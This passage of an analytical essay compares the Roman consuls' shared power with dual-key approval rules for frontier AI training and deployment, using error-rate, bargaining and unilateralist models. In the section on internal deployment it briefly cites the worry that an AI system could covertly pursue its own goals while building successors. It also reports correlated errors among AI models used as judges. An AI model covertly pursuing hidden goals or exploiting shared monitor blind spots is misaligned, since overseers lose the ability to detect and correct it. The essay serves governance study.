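# The two Roman consuls as a model for dual-key approval of frontier AI training and deployment

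## How the two consuls shared power, and how a dual-key rule differs

The consulship was the highest regular office of the Roman Republic. Each year an assembly of citizens elected two consuls, who headed the civil government and commanded Rome's main armies. Both held the full power of the office for twelve months, and either could block the other. Roman tradition dates the office to 509 BC, after a group of aristocrats drove out the last king, and Romans kept electing or appointing pairs of consuls for nearly a thousand years. Historians use the word collegiality for the practice of giving one office to two or more holders with equal power.

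Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, make decisions that can be hard to undo and that affect people far outside the company. One safeguard is to make such a decision depend on two keyholders, which are people or bodies who must consent to it or who can block it by objecting. Rome's two consuls were equal keyholders at the head of a state, but they worked under a veto rule, which let either act alone unless the other objected. Dual approval for AI usually means a stricter dual-key rule, under which nothing happens until both parties actively consent. Writers on AI governance have so far mentioned the consuls only in passing, so any lessons for AI are inferences from Roman history, not established findings.

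### One office, held twice over

Each consul held *imperium*, a word from the Latin verb for "to command". Devereaux, in *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IIIb*, explains it as the power to use violence on behalf of the community, including leading armies and running courts. Greek city-states commonly divided a king's old religious, judicial and military powers among different officials. The Romans treated *imperium* as indivisible and gave all of it to both consuls.

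Theodor Mommsen stressed in his still-influential nineteenth-century *History of Rome* that each consul held supreme power in full and used it independently, as the king had, rather than holding it jointly with his colleague. If one consul forbade what the other ordered, the two commands cancelled out. In Mommsen's view, the Romans wanted to keep royal power undiminished, so they gave it to two men who could neutralise each other when necessary. The formal way to block an action was intercession, by which a magistrate (an elected official) stopped an action by a colleague or junior.

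In wartime the Senate, the council that advised the magistrates, usually sent the two consuls to different places, each with an army of about 20,000. Mommsen held that this division of labour was not binding and that either consul could lawfully intervene in the other's business. When the two armies joined, the consuls commanded on alternate days. If one consul died, the voters elected a replacement at once, so that there were always two.

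Other people could stop a consul too. The Senate controlled his money and his right to conscript. Inside the city, the tribunes of the plebs, officials elected by the non-patrician citizens, could veto him, and a citizen facing a flogging or execution could appeal to the people. A consul also had reason to be careful because he had to win election before his year in office and could face trial after it. Brennan (2014) points out in *Power and Process under the Republican “Constitution”* that the Republic never had a written constitution. Its officials relied on statutes, ancestral custom and precedent, along with a general expectation that men in power would not use all of it. Historians therefore reconstruct the "rules" of the consulship from practice, and they do not all agree.

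### A month in Rome

In the middle of the first century BC, when both consuls were in Rome, they took turns leading, and the one whose turn it was held the fasces. These changed hands every month. The fasces were bundles of wooden rods, strapped around an axe only outside the city. Attendants called lictors carried them in front of a magistrate, with twelve lictors for a consul. In *The Fasces*, Brennan (2023) describes them as a portable kit for punishment, which the Romans displayed to inspire both respect and fear.

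According to Kimberley Webb's *Collegiality and Religious Authority in the Roman Republic* (2022), the consul who had come first in the election normally took the first month, unless the two agreed otherwise. A law of 18 BC, under the emperor Augustus, gave priority to the consul with more children. Aulus Gellius, an antiquarian of the second century AD, wrote in *Noctes Atticae* that men with the legal right to the first month usually yielded it to a colleague who was much older, of much higher rank or entering a second consulship.

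The consul with the fasces had the initiative, meaning the right to start public business. He could call the Senate together, put a question to it and bring a bill before the people. Brennan describes the other consul's power as "dormant, except for obstruction". According to Webb, the other consul could intercede, still commanded his own army and could still take the auspices, that is, look for the signs of Jupiter's approval required before any major public act. He could not start public business without his colleague's cooperation unless the matter fell within his own command or his colleague was incapacitated.

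Mommsen thought both consuls judged cases in the city at the same time and used the monthly rotation only if they came into conflict. This makes the rotation a tie-breaker, whereas for Brennan and Webb it decides in advance which consul may begin.

Officials other than the consuls could also convene the Senate. A list by the scholar Varro, which Gellius also preserves in *Noctes Atticae*, names those who could do so by custom: the dictator (a temporary sole commander), consuls, praetors, tribunes of the plebs, the interrex who held elections when there was no consul to do so, and the prefect of the city. Varro lists "consuls" without distinguishing the one who had the fasces from the one who did not. If Webb is right about the initiative, the consul without the fasces needed his colleague's cooperation to convene the Senate, but a tribune with no tie to either consul could still call a meeting.

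To intercede, a consul had to say "I forbid" in person, and Devereaux remarks that anyone determined to stop a colleague had to be ready to follow him around day after day. A consul could also take the much less targeted step of declaring a *iustitium*, a halt to all public business. This stopped a meeting of the Senate, or an assembly if the voters had not yet split into their voting groups.

A consul who wanted a law first published the bill and later put it to the vote in an assembly, over which only one man could preside. If the January consul published a bill and the vote fell in February, the fasces had by then passed to his colleague. Webb, following the historian Frederik Vervaet, concludes that a bill one consul presented in his own month would often need his colleague's support in the next. The colleague could either let the proposer take the vote or summon the assembly himself.

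Jean-Louis Ferrary, whose work Webb reports, found that the two consuls often proposed laws together, especially when the Senate had asked for the measure. He suspected that this was the general rule unless one consul had already left the city. Such laws carried both consuls' names, as in the *lex Gabinia Calpurnia* of 58 BC, which gave immunity to the island of Delos. Calpurnius had come first in the election, but he probably let Gabinius, who had connections to Delos, act as first proposer.

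Rome came close to a dual-key rule here, because a bill that straddled two months needed the February consul to act. The likeness is only partial, since the fasces would return to the January consul in March. If his colleague did nothing, he could presumably wait, so inaction only delayed the bill by a month. To kill it, the colleague had to appear and forbid it. This is a deduction from the calendar, not something a Roman writer reports.

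Kaj Sandberg (2004), in *Consular Legislation in pre-Sullan Rome*, argues that this picture fits only the last decades of the Republic and that scholars have wrongly applied it to earlier centuries. He found that the technical verbs for publishing a bill and putting it to the vote never appear in Latin accounts of consuls and civil laws in the middle Republic. Modern lists of statutes obscure this gap. For instance, the standard list credits a bribery law of 159 BC to that year's two consuls, but the only evidence is a note in a summary of Livy's history that a law on bribery passed. Michael Crawford has objected that Sandberg makes too much of the reforms of Sulla, the general who remade the political system in the late 80s BC, since some of the changes came earlier.

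The consuls' whereabouts support the same conclusion, independently of Sandberg's argument about verbs. *The republic and its highest office*, by Beck, Duplá and colleagues, explains that in the centuries of expansion almost all consuls left for their wars after a few weeks in Rome, or two or three months at most. A pair that parted in February had hardly begun to alternate. After Sulla, consuls gradually began staying about ten months or the full year. A full year of monthly turns in the city, with bills carrying over from one consul's month to the other's, was therefore normal only for the last generation or so before the civil wars.

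### What the sharing was for

According to the ancient writers, only one consul at a time displayed the full royal insignia because two consuls doing so would have looked like two kings. Modern historians have looked for a purpose in how the office worked, and the oldest school, which goes back to Mommsen, finds it in the veto, or intercession. Francesco De Martino, in this tradition, wrote that each consul had all the *imperium* and could use it independently, while his colleague could only forbid. Jochen Bleicken thought intercession was meant to produce agreement, because a man who knows that his colleague can undo an act will settle the matter with him beforehand. Beck and colleagues likewise describe intercession as a device against abuse that also favoured consensus.

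Andrew Lintott, whose view Webb finds more convincing, thought collegiality was worth less as a check than as an "insurance policy" against an official's death, illness or absence. Chief magistrates spent more and more of their time on campaign, and somebody had to be available to do the work. Similarly, Livy says voters filled six places in another Roman office so that the state would still have magistrates if some fell ill.

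Lintott's argument explains why there were two consuls, but it explains the veto less well, since a spare official does not need the power to obstruct the man he stands in for. The rule that a dead consul must be replaced at once fits either theory. Devereaux thinks it ensured that neither consul was ever without a check, but it would equally have ensured that there was always a spare.

Two officials can check or replace each other without taking turns, so those functions don't explain why the consuls alternated monthly. Andrew Drummond thought alternation was mainly meant "to prevent clashes between the consuls", and that stripping each man of power for half his year would have violated the equality central to the office. In Vervaet's similar explanation, alternation gave the Romans a single, coherent high command while keeping the consuls equal in rank, because each was supreme in turn.

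Vervaet's account of the alternation is the most persuasive, though it may make Roman practice sound tidier than it was. He allows that the consuls could agree to set the turn aside out of respect for one man's dignity, seniority or earlier consulship. Nathan Rosenstein, reviewing Vervaet's book for the history journal sehepunkte (2015), concluded that with so many exceptions the rules begin to look more like guidelines. The two equal consuls stayed out of each other's way partly because they belonged to one small class and shared its sense of rank, which a modern institution would not acquire by copying the rotation.

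### How old was the monthly turn?

Roman writers placed the alternation in the first year of the Republic but disagreed about who began it. Cicero credited Publius Valerius Publicola, who took office partway through 509 BC and is supposed to have sent his lictors to walk before his older colleague. Dionysius of Halicarnassus credited the first pair, Brutus and Collatinus, acting together. Livy wrote that Brutus had the fasces first, with his colleague's consent. Cicero wrote more than 450 years after the supposed event, and Livy and Dionysius wrote even later.

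Few historians now accept all of the story. Beck and colleagues note that scholars still dispute whether the earliest Republic had two equal heads or one chief magistrate, and that detailed and more reliable information about the consulship begins only after a set of laws of 367/6 BC. Brennan thinks historians can speak confidently about how the fasces were used only from the late third and early second centuries BC, when Romans began to write history and artists first showed the emblem. He is still sure that consuls took turns with them in the historical period, whenever the practice began.

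Christopher Simpson went much further in *The fasces and the “custom of alternation”* (2005). As Webb reports his argument, Julius Caesar invented the monthly alternation when he was consul in 59 BC, and later writers projected it back to the founding of the Republic. Simpson held that taking turns was incompatible with both collegiality and a right of intercession. If each consul had full power, it is hard to see how he could lose the use of it every other month.

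The dispute arises from a sentence in Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*. Suetonius wrote that Caesar "revived a by-gone custom" for the months when he did not have the fasces, with an orderly walking in front of him and his lictors following behind. On a plain reading, the old custom is the order of the procession, and Suetonius takes the months without the fasces for granted. Simpson's subtitle, "Retrojection not restoration?", raises the possibility that there was no old custom to revive.

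Vervaet replied that alternation arose precisely because collegiality had to be reconciled with unified command, and Webb agrees, treating it as a core feature of the office that made shared power workable. This answers the charge of incompatibility but doesn't settle the date, since a custom that made sense in 509 BC could still have been invented in 59. Cicero's testimony doesn't settle it either, because he wrote about Publicola several years after Caesar's consulship. The Greek historian Polybius, who died before Caesar was born, provides better evidence. He described command on alternate days as the consuls' usual practice in the field. He was writing about days and armies, not months in the city, but he shows that Romans knew the principle of taking turns by the middle of the second century BC, which makes an invention from nothing in 59 unlikely.

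If Simpson were right after all, the two consuls would still have been equals with a veto, but for most of the Republic they would have governed without monthly turns. Any lesson about taking turns to lead in civil business would then rest on a very short period.

### Silence under the two rules

Suppose the consul with the fasces has called an assembly to vote on his bill that day, and his colleague is ill at a country house and sends no one. The vote goes ahead. It would also go ahead if the colleague stood silent in the Forum, because a veto counts only when someone speaks it. Now suppose two bodies hold keys over the training of a large AI model, and their agreement requires both to sign. If one signs but the other has postponed its meeting and sends no reply, the training does not begin.

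In both cases one party wanted to act and the other did not respond, and the results are opposite. If the first party is in favour, the possibilities are these:

| Second party's response | Veto rule | Dual-key rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consents | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Objects | Stops | Stops |
| Is silent or absent | Goes ahead | Does not happen |

The two rules differ only in the default (the bottom row), which is what happens if the two keyholders do not agree or one stays silent. If both always turned up and answered yes or no, the rules would produce the same results.

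The difference is large in practice, as Lintott's insurance policy shows. In Rome one available consul was enough, since the man out of turn could act if his colleague was incapacitated. If each officeholder is available nine days in ten, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is available is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. A dual-key rule needs both, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A single officeholder would be available 90% of the time, so adding a second makes the Roman system more dependable and the dual-key system less so. Deputies can close some of the gap, though each one is another person who can give approval. Absences are also not always independent. For example, one war could take both consuls away together.

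The two rules also put the work on different people. Under a veto rule, the objector has to find out what is happening, arrive in time and openly refuse. Under a dual-key rule, the party that wants to act has to win consent, and a keyholder with doubts can wait. A veto is therefore worth little to someone who hears of the decision afterwards. This is a bigger problem with an AI company, which does much of its work on its own computers, than with a Roman consul, who acted in the open before the Senate or a crowd in the Forum.

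The name the parties give their arrangement may be misleading. If a keyholder has thirty days to answer and silence then counts as consent, that keyholder has a veto, even if the contract uses the term "dual approval". Conversely, a veto that applies automatically until its holder lifts it is a dual-key rule. Neither rule determines who may propose an action. The Romans settled that separately by having the consuls take turns holding the initiative, and the designers of a dual-key system would have to settle it too.

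### The AI decisions at issue

Arguments about frontier AI often concern four decisions that a company makes. The first is whether to start a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. The second is whether to continue the run once it is under way. The third and fourth are whether to deploy the resulting model, or put it to use, inside the company and outside it.

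In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, or release, makes it available to the public or to private customers. They argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them, because a company gains more from using a strong system to speed up its own research than from selling access to it. They worry most about a system that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors.

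If that is right, a keyholder who controls only external release intervenes late. Release is easy to notice, but internal deployment may look like just a change in which employees can use which model, and Stix and colleagues stress how little outsiders know about it. A veto rule would be weak for internal deployment unless the company also had to give notice beforehand. A dual-key rule would be stronger in principle, because the company could not properly proceed without asking, but it would still need some way to detect a company that did not ask.

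Continuing a training run is a difficult case for a dual-key rule because the run is already under way, and the effect of silence depends on which decision needs both keyholders' consent. If both must consent before the run may continue past a certain point, one keyholder's silence halts it. If both must consent before anyone may stop the run, one keyholder's silence keeps it going, and either can block the other's attempt to stop it. A drafter who wants caution has to require both keyholders' consent to continue, and has to set the dates on which they must decide again.

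## What two-party approval should do to errors, delay and bargaining

A second keyholder can catch a bad decision but can also block a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, so a dual-key rule is a hierarchy with two reviewers. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, even if another reviewer rejects the project.

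Requiring two approvals reduces false approvals, where a bad proposal passes, but increases false rejections, where a good one is blocked. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 10% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A bad proposal then passes only if both reviewers err, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A good proposal is blocked if either reviewer errs, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), again compared with 10%.

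The second key therefore prevents nine false approvals in every 100 bad proposals and adds nine false rejections in every 100 good ones. The value of that trade depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one proposal in 20 is bad, the second key is worth having only when a false approval does more than 19 times the harm of a false rejection. Few software updates would meet that test, but a training run that might produce a system nobody can control could meet it easily. Someone who thinks that danger is remote will put the share of bad proposals far below one in 20 and therefore require a higher ratio.

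### Shared mistakes and missed cases

Reviewers often read the same documents and have the same training, so they tend to make errors on the same cases. If each has an error rate p, the chance that both err is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where r is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the reviewers always err together). With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the chance that both err is 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%, and the chance that at least one errs is 20% − 5.5%, or 14.5%.

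| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two keys, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Two keys, error correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Veto rule, second party reviews half the cases | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Dual-key rule, second party answers in half the cases | 0.5% | 59.5% |

The last two rows assume independent errors. Under a veto rule, the cases that the second party misses go ahead on the first party's judgement, with its 10% error rates. If the second party misses half the cases, the rate of wrong approvals is 5.5%, the average of 10% and 1%, and the rate of wrong refusals is 14.5%, the average of 10% and 19%. The rates are the same when the second party studies every case but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first party's. Someone who counted only the outcomes could not tell these problems apart, although missed cases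 call for earlier notice and correlated errors call for different evidence. The calculation also assumes that the missed half is random. If the first party can choose which decisions to publicise, the veto will be worth less.

The same inattention has the opposite effect under a dual-key rule. Hardly any bad proposals get through, but nearly 60% of the good ones fail, mostly because nobody answered. Many of these good proposals would only be delayed if the second party eventually replied.

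Companies increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other models, and researchers have now directly measured how correlated these models' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, if two such models held the keys and each was wrong 8% of the time, they would let through about 4.8% of bad proposals, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

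The evidence is mixed on whether giving the second key to another company's model would reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), errors also become more alike as models become more capable.

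The weaker open models' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' mistakes, but the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time. Pairing one of them with a leading model would reduce false approvals only from about 4.8% to 3.6%, while raising false rejections from about 11% to 38%. The second reviewer therefore has to be accurate, as well as prone to different mistakes. Choosing between two answers is a much narrower task than approving a training run, so these figures are only a rough guide.

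Hospitals have tried two-person checks for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

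The required checks had no clear effect on errors. The best estimate was an 11% cut in the odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% cut to a 21% rise. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29% lower, although those nurses may have been more careful to begin with. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or rush these checks for reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They also note that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observers on children's wards found the process behind the second signature "performative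 at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check on an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

If each reviewer relies on the other to catch mistakes, both will make more errors. Two reviewers who each err 17% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, approve about as many bad proposals as one careful reviewer who errs 10% of the time. They also wrongly reject about 24% of good proposals, compared with 10% for the single reviewer. Adding a second reviewer can therefore make decisions worse overall if it makes both reviewers even modestly less careful.

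### Starting and stopping

All these figures concern permission to start something. If stopping a training run also needs both keys, one worried keyholder cannot stop it. Suppose each keyholder recognises a real danger 90% of the time, independently of the other. The run then stops in 81% of dangerous cases if both must agree to stop it, and in 99% if either can stop it alone.

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants face this trade-off. In Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), adding a second device and letting either one trigger a shutdown cuts the chance of failing to shut down when necessary from 3.3% to 0.14%, but doubles the rate of false shutdowns. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, requiring both devices to agree reduces false shutdowns but doubles the chance of failing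 to stop in a real emergency.

A cautious design would therefore require both keyholders' approval to start a run and allow either to stop it. The Roman veto is a suitable model for the power to stop a run, but giving each keyholder that power would cause many false alarms. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting at each review, and both review a harmless run at ten points, the run has only a 12% chance of finishing without a stoppage.

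If a stopped run can resume only when both keyholders agree, either one can make the pause permanent. If the developer can restart it alone, the pause has little effect. A pause of fixed length avoids both problems, but the parties will have to bargain over its length.

### The power to make the offer

Somebody has to write the proposals that the reviewers judge. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied referendums on local spending in which an official makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters refuse, spending goes to a level fixed by law. In Oregon, for instance, this fallback for a school district depended on what it had spent in 1916. They showed that an official who wants a large budget gains most when the fallback is bad for voters, because voters will then accept almost anything else.

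The same logic applies to two keyholders. In a simple example, their options range from 0, no deployment of a model, to 10, unrestricted release, and the status quo is 0. A, the developer, wants 10, while B, the reviewer, wants a limited trial at 3. Each prefers outcomes nearer its own ideal. They take turns proposing changes, and neither can make a change without the other's consent.

With the same preferences and the same rule, the outcome can depend on who moves first. If A moves first and B is short-sighted, A can get 6, which is as far from B's ideal of 3 as the status quo of 0 is. B is therefore indifferent, and we assume it accepts. B would later like to return to 3, but A blocks any reduction, so policy stays at 6. If B moves first, it proposes 3. A accepts because 3 is closer than 0 to its ideal of 10, and B then blocks every increase, so policy stays at 3.

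When A moves first, B can use its key to block anything above 6, but it gains nothing else, because the outcome is exactly as far from B's ideal as before. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no is always in this position. Taking turns with the initiative, as the Roman consuls did, would let B make its own offer.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official could not change the fall-back, but an AI developer sometimes can. If developer A starts using the model internally without asking, it may move the fall-back from 0 to, say, 7. Because any change needs both keys, A can then veto a return to 3. A does better this way than by asking first, which would have got it only 6. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the fall-back at no deployment, whatever the developer has already done.

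### Waiting for a turn

A far-sighted B would veto 6, accept the status quo for one turn and then propose 3. During that turn B is three steps from its ideal, no worse off than at 6, and afterwards it gets exactly what it wants. Taking turns can therefore cause delay, because each party has a reason to block the other and wait.

A can avoid the veto if it anticipates it. Suppose B values each turn at 90% of the one before. Accepting 3.3 now and for good is as attractive to B as waiting a turn for 3, so A can offer 3.3 and get an agreement at once. Because B is able to wait, A loses almost half of what it could have got from a short-sighted reviewer, even though there is no delay. Delay occurs if A misjudges B's patience or preferences and asks for too much.

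Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) makes this reasoning precise for two people dividing the value of a deal. They alternate offers until one accepts, and each round of delay leaves the deal with a fraction d of its previous value. The person receiving an offer could refuse and propose next round, so the offer must be worth at least d times a proposer's share. The first proposer offers exactly that and keeps a share x, where 1 − x = d × x, so x = 1/(1 + d).

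The first proposer gets 50.3% when the parties are patient, with d at 0.99, and 66.7% when they are hurried, with d at 0.5. Shorter turns, like greater patience, reduce the first proposer's advantage. If a deal loses 1% of its value a day, the first proposer gets about 57% when turns last 30 days and 50.3% when they last one day. By this measure, the consuls' monthly turns in the city gave the man who went first a larger advantage than their daily turns in the field.

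Unequal patience matters much more. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the proposer's own value of d and d₂ is the other party's. If the developer is in a hurry (d₁ = 0.5) and the reviewer is patient (d₂ = 0.9), the developer gets only 18% despite proposing first. If the two values are swapped, the first proposer gets 91%. A company racing its competitors would have to concede a great deal to a reviewer who could wait, and would have a strong motive to try to bypass the reviewer.

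With full information, the parties in Rubinstein's model agree immediately, but real people agree less readily. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness, learning and rationality all affected the outcome, and that participants tended to refuse unequal offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) showed that even fully rational and fully informed parties can delay agreement when their actions during the dispute affect what each earns in the meantime. A developer that can keep training other models during a dispute is in a similar position.

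A reviewer has another reason to refuse when its preferences are secret. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who does not know what the veto holder wants. The veto holder may turn down an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. But this can backfire, because the proposer may begin with a modest offer that only a strict veto holder would accept. The proposer can then take a refusal as a sign that the veto holder is more lenient, and demand more.

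Timing also depends on who the parties expect to hold the keys later. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model (*Dynamics of Policymaking*, 2016), an agreement becomes the status quo for later bargaining, and both parties may be replaced. A proposer who wants major change holds back now if they expect a sympathetic veto holder later, because a partial reform would make that veto holder less willing to go further. If they expect deadlock, they hurry to reach an agreement. The paper's example is the left-wing Labour members who helped defeat a reform of the House of Lords in 1969 because they wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that improving it would prolong its life.

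Ortner, in *A theory of political gridlock*, finds that two parties may fail to agree when an election is near and their popularity is similar. A consul could outwait a colleague whose year was about to end, but his own year would end at the same time.

Two keyholders who expect to deal with each other for years may instead agree too easily. Each can approve something the other badly wants in return for the same favour later. Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left such vote-trading out of their model, and the error-rate calculations also leave it out, since they assume that both reviewers are trying to get the answer right. When keyholders trade approvals, the second key protects the second keyholder's interests, and it protects the public only if those interests happen to match the public's.

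### When one party can act, or block, alone

Even reviewers with good motives can produce bad results as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. Because any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken. The more people there are, the more likely someone is to seriously overestimate its value.

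Let p be the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken action is then 29% with two people and about 50% with four.

A dual-key rule removes this danger among the keyholders but creates the opposite one. When any one party can block, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides. If the true value is +1, there is a 29% chance that at least one of two keyholders will wrongly refuse. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases "spoiling" and point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

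They also calculate how people should adjust. If either of two people can act alone, and good and bad projects are equally common, each should act only when the estimated value is above 0.54, rather than above zero. By symmetry, a keyholder who can block alone should do so only when the estimate is below −0.54. So a reviewer who knows that a careful colleague must also sign has good reason to be more lenient than a lone reviewer. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this leniency from the nurses' habit of relying on each other. The advice is also less suitable when the worst possible harm is far larger than the best possible benefit, because the calculation assumes a symmetrical bell curve.

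*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a curse. Its case centres on a point Bostrom and colleagues concede, that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They reply that history may have had too little independent action for other reasons, such as deference to authority, and that successes may be easier to remember than failures. Whether unilateral action does more good than harm overall remains open, but the dispute suggests being more wary of a second key where a mistake is easy to reverse, since trying things out then does little lasting harm.

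A two-key rule in one company doesn't bind its rivals. If four companies could each take the harmful action in the example above, and each had a single decision-maker, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 50%. With two independent keyholders in every company, it would fall to about 10%, but a company without a second key would still have a 16% chance of acting on its own. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on whether to cool the climate artificially. Four promise to respect the result, but the fifth wants a vote and intends to go ahead regardless. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the others might reasonably exclude it, which would be fairer to the four but would not stop the fifth from acting.

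### Six predictions

These models suggest what to expect when two parties share control of an important decision. The predictions are inferred from simplified cases, and evidence from Roman, military and AI history can support or weaken them.

1. A second keyholder who relies on the first one's account of the evidence will stop few bad decisions. One who investigates separately will stop more of them, and will also block more good ones.
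2. The party that can better live with the default will get better terms. Each side will therefore try to control what happens if they disagree, sometimes by acting before it asks.
3. Disputes will bunch around deadlines, elections and changes of turn. A party that expects a better position soon will stall, and the party in more of a hurry will concede more or look for a way round the rule.
4. Keyholders who deal with each other repeatedly, or who gain from the same decision, will tend to trade approvals at the expense of people who hold no key.
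5. Under a veto rule, bad decisions will get through because the objector was absent or heard too late. Under a dual-key rule, good decisions will stall because someone did not answer, and some reviewers will use silence to avoid an open refusal.
6. A party that badly wants to act will ignore a veto or a missing approval unless someone else can make it stop, or the action is physically impossible without the second key.

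## When Rome changed the rule: dictators, decemvirs and censors

The Romans sometimes departed from the consular veto rule by setting one man, a dictator, over both consuls. According to tradition, they also twice replaced the consuls with a board of ten in the fifth century BC. In 58 BC a new law brought another pair of magistrates, the censors, close to a dual-key rule. These changes allow a rough test of the six predictions, although the evidence for the early changes is poor.

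### One man over both consuls

A dictator was a temporary magistrate who outranked the consuls while he carried out a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The consuls stayed in office but could not block him. He chose a deputy, the master of the horse. In a passage Webb quotes, Livy explains that a person threatened by one consul could turn to the other for help, but a person threatened by a dictator had no equal magistrate to turn to. Custom required a dictator to resign as soon as he finished his task. Ancient writers say he could serve for at most six months, though some modern historians doubt this was a firm rule. The Romans used the office at least 85 times in three centuries, according to *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, a companion to a book by the historian Mark Wilson.

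One consul named the dictator, usually at the Senate's request. He did not need his colleague's agreement, and his colleague could not veto the choice, even though it would suspend the veto itself. This let the more easily alarmed consul decide for both, which is the danger that Bostrom and colleagues describe. But a consul had a reason to hesitate, because the dictator would outrank him too.

Livy's *Ab urbe condita* describes a dispute over naming a dictator in 431 BC. The consuls were Titus Quinctius Poenus Cincinnatus and Julius Mento, whose first name was either Gaius or Gnaeus (The Partial Historians, *Episode 133*, 2023). They quarrelled about almost everything, but both refused to name a dictator. The Senate appealed to the tribunes, and the consuls gave way when the tribunes threatened them with prison. They still could not agree on who should make the nomination, so they drew lots.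 Quinctius won and named his own father-in-law, Aulus Postumius Tubertus. Postumius then made Lucius Julius his master of the horse. He may have meant this as a consolation to Mento, who came from the same clan, but Livy does not say so.

Either consul could lawfully have named a dictator without the other. Drawing lots prevented a race between them and meant that neither could gain by stalling in the way prediction 3 describes. But it did not make the choice of dictator a compromise. In the earlier example of a developer and a short-sighted reviewer, drawing lots for the first proposal would result in a deployment level of 6 or 3, each equally likely. A reviewer who thought one of those outcomes catastrophic would have good reason to refuse the draw.

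The threat of prison is also relevant to prediction 6, that a determined party will ignore a veto unless an outsider can stop it. In 431 BC both consuls refused to act, and again only an outsider with the power to punish them could change their minds. The story may not be true, however. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* reports that Wilson lists 20 dictatorships before 367 BC, and that the historian Timothy Cornell considers many of the early ones extremely doubtful.

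### Quarrels or absences?

Mommsen thought the Romans designed the dictatorship to temporarily remove "the disadvantages of divided power", especially in war. Livy's account of a campaign in 426 BC fits this view. Three commanders of equal rank marched against the Etruscan city of Veii, each insisting on his own plan, and their conflicting orders confused the army. Livy writes (in a 1912 translation) that they showed "how useless a divided command is in war". The Romans then appointed a dictator.

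Most dictators were not appointed after a quarrel between the consuls, so the office was probably not mainly a cure for divided power. *The Early Roman Dictatorship*, a 2022 conference paper, describes the dictator as a third, temporary consul who supplemented the other two. Easton (2010) likewise found that dictators in the Second Samnite War, in the late fourth century BC, were extra commanders or stand-ins with no power above the consuls. Dictators celebrated only five of about 75 triumphs (victory parades) between 363 and 264 BC, which suggests that the consuls kept the best commands. During the first two wars with Carthage, the Romans appointed dictators 20 times just to hold elections that the consuls could not hold.

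*Ultimum auxilium* (2024) disputes this newer theory and argues that the dictatorship never lost its emergency role. Both sides could be right about different appointments. Even so, the Romans seem to have needed a substitute magistrate more often than someone to settle disputes between the consuls, which supports the part of prediction 5 about absent keyholders. If absence is the usual problem, the remedy is a deputy with only the missing person's powers, which is much less than authority over both keyholders.

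### A consul without a colleague

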